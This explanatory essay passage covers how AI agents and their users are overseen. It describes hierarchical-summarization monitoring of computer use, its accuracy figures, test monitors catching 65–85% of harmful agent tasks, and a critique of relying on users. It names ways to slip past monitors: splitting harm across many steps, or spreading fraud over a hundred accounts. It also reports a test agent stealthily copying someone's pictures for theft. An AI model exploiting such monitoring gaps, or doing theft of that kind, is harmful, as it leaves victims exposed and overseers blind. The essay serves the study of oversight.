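The lead researcher in the fruit fly lab had devised a check of this kind. In another task, an agent had to label when each leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for two waves in opposite phase. If they weren't there, an earlier step in the analysis had gone wrong. The plot took seconds to read and relied on what he knew about flies, but it couldn't catch every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the waves still look right.

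### Harm that no single step contains

A reviewer can understand every action an agent takes and still miss the harm. For example, a user who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their ads. The fraud takes thousands of clicks, so a reviewer can't identify it from any single one.

Companies often monitor AI use with classifiers, programs that score each interaction for harm. Suppose a classifier gives every click a score of 0.02. A tester and a fraudster who each make 400 clicks then have the same average score and the same total. The scores leave out the facts that would distinguish the two users, such as which pages they visited.

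In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic dealt with this when it first let its models operate computers:

1. A language model summarizes each interaction. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (pieces of words), and the summary a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world.
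2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It cites typical interactions as evidence.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm. Its instructions describe known kinds of misuse, but tell it to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.
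4. A person reads the flagged reports. If a report seems to show a violation, the person checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

The reviewer starts with the high-level summaries and then reads the evidence. The citations make up for some of what the summaries omit.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the individual summaries with the originals, and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. At that rate, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 that were too inaccurate. These errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, because the pattern appears in hundreds of other summaries, but they could matter a great deal if the harm lay in a single interaction. That is a good reason to keep the ordinary classifiers as well, as Anthropic does. Reviewers also open the originals only after a report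 looks suspicious, so they have little chance of discovering that a reassuring report was wrong.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the method outside Anthropic, on AI monitors watching agents attempt harmful tasks. The monitors usually caught between 65% and 85% of these tasks. In one case, an agent copied someone's pictures into an upload folder for its user to steal. A monitor that saw only the commands judged this harmless, but a monitor that also saw the agent's instructions and reasoning recognized the theft. The instructions included the word "stealthily", which made the theft easier to recognize. Summarizing in two stages improved detection further, especially for the stronger model.

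However, the score counted only harmful tasks, so it ignored false alarms. Each task was also a single short run, so the results show whether summaries help a monitor connect several steps, but not whether they reveal a pattern across hundreds of interactions.

A fraudster could spread the clicks over a hundred accounts, and each account would look innocent in its own report. Anthropic has a separate system for catching this, which groups similar conversations from many users. *Clio* (2024) describes how the company has used it to find attempts at large-scale abuse.

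### The case against relying on the user

Passi and Singh think companies expect too much of users. They quote OpenAI's promise to users, made when it announced an agent for ChatGPT, that "you're always in control". In their view, people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and can step in on time. Companies tend to provide a way of stepping in, such as a pause button, because that is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, but users can't tell when to pause the agent without such an account.

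They argue that users therefore become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. There is some evidence that people with little choice also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software left each person with six, four, two or one of six possible actions. People with one action made better decisions because the software had removed the bad options. But they felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and they didn't hold the drone's developer more responsible instead.

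A permission prompt also gives users one action to accept or refuse, so they may feel the same way about commands they allow. The comparison is imperfect because refusing a dangerous command prevents the damage, while refusing to act couldn't save the drone.

Defenders of human review can answer some of this criticism. The examples from the biology lab show that agents fail in ways that are hard to see, but we can't tell from one lab how often this happens. And human oversight worked in the fruit fly case, where the scientists caught an error that an automatic check of the answer had passed. Passi and Singh would probably agree, since they complain that most users lack the scientists' time and expertise.

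Defenders can also object to Passi and Singh's description of written reasoning as an explanation that a model produces after the fact and a poor substitute for a reliable record. Current models write much of their reasoning before they act, and monitors that read it generally catch more than monitors that don't. Passi and Singh's criticism is fairer when people read the reasoning, because people did badly at working out which sentence had influenced which.

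The report's recommendation that companies let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it also needs testing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built something very similar, and their participants became faster and more confident without catching more errors. The report also advises organizations that use agents to give reviewers time, authority and relevant expertise. This advice fits the fruit fly case better, but it costs more to follow.

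Whether that cost is worthwhile depends on how much an error would cost. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, each review takes four minutes, and the agent is wrong in 5% of jobs. A reviewer who catches 13 of every 24 errors prevents an error in about 2.7% of jobs. If we ignore good work that the reviewer wrongly rejects, a $4 review is worthwhile when an average error costs more than about $148. By that standard, somebody should check a payroll run, but a family planning four trips to the aquarium probably doesn't need a reviewer.
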